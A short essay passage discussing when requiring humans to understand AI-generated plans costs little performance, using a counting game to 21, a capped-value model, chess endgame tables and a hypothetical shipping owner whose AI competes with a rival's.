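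The cost can also stop growing because the task has a limit. Engels and colleagues tested their three phases on a game in which two players take turns adding 1 to 4 to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Models play better as they become more capable, until they find the perfect strategy and can't improve further. A person can learn that strategy, which is to always leave the count at 1, 6, 11 or 16, in a minute, so at that limit requiring understandable plans doesn't reduce performance.

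A limit on how good a plan can be caps the loss, and it gives people time to catch up once the machine stops improving. In the model above, if no plan could be worth more than 4 standard deviations above the average, an owner who understood 1% of a million plans would already be close to that limit, at 3.85. The best plan may still be hard to understand, though. Thompson's table plays its ending perfectly, and Berliner and Day couldn't follow it.

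Some of Anna's decisions have limits like this. There is a shortest safe route between two ports and a minimum amount of fuel that a given hull can burn, so an AI that has nearly reached those limits can't get much further ahead of her. Her profit over ten years has no such limit, because it depends on what Ben's AI does, and that AI improves as fast as hers.
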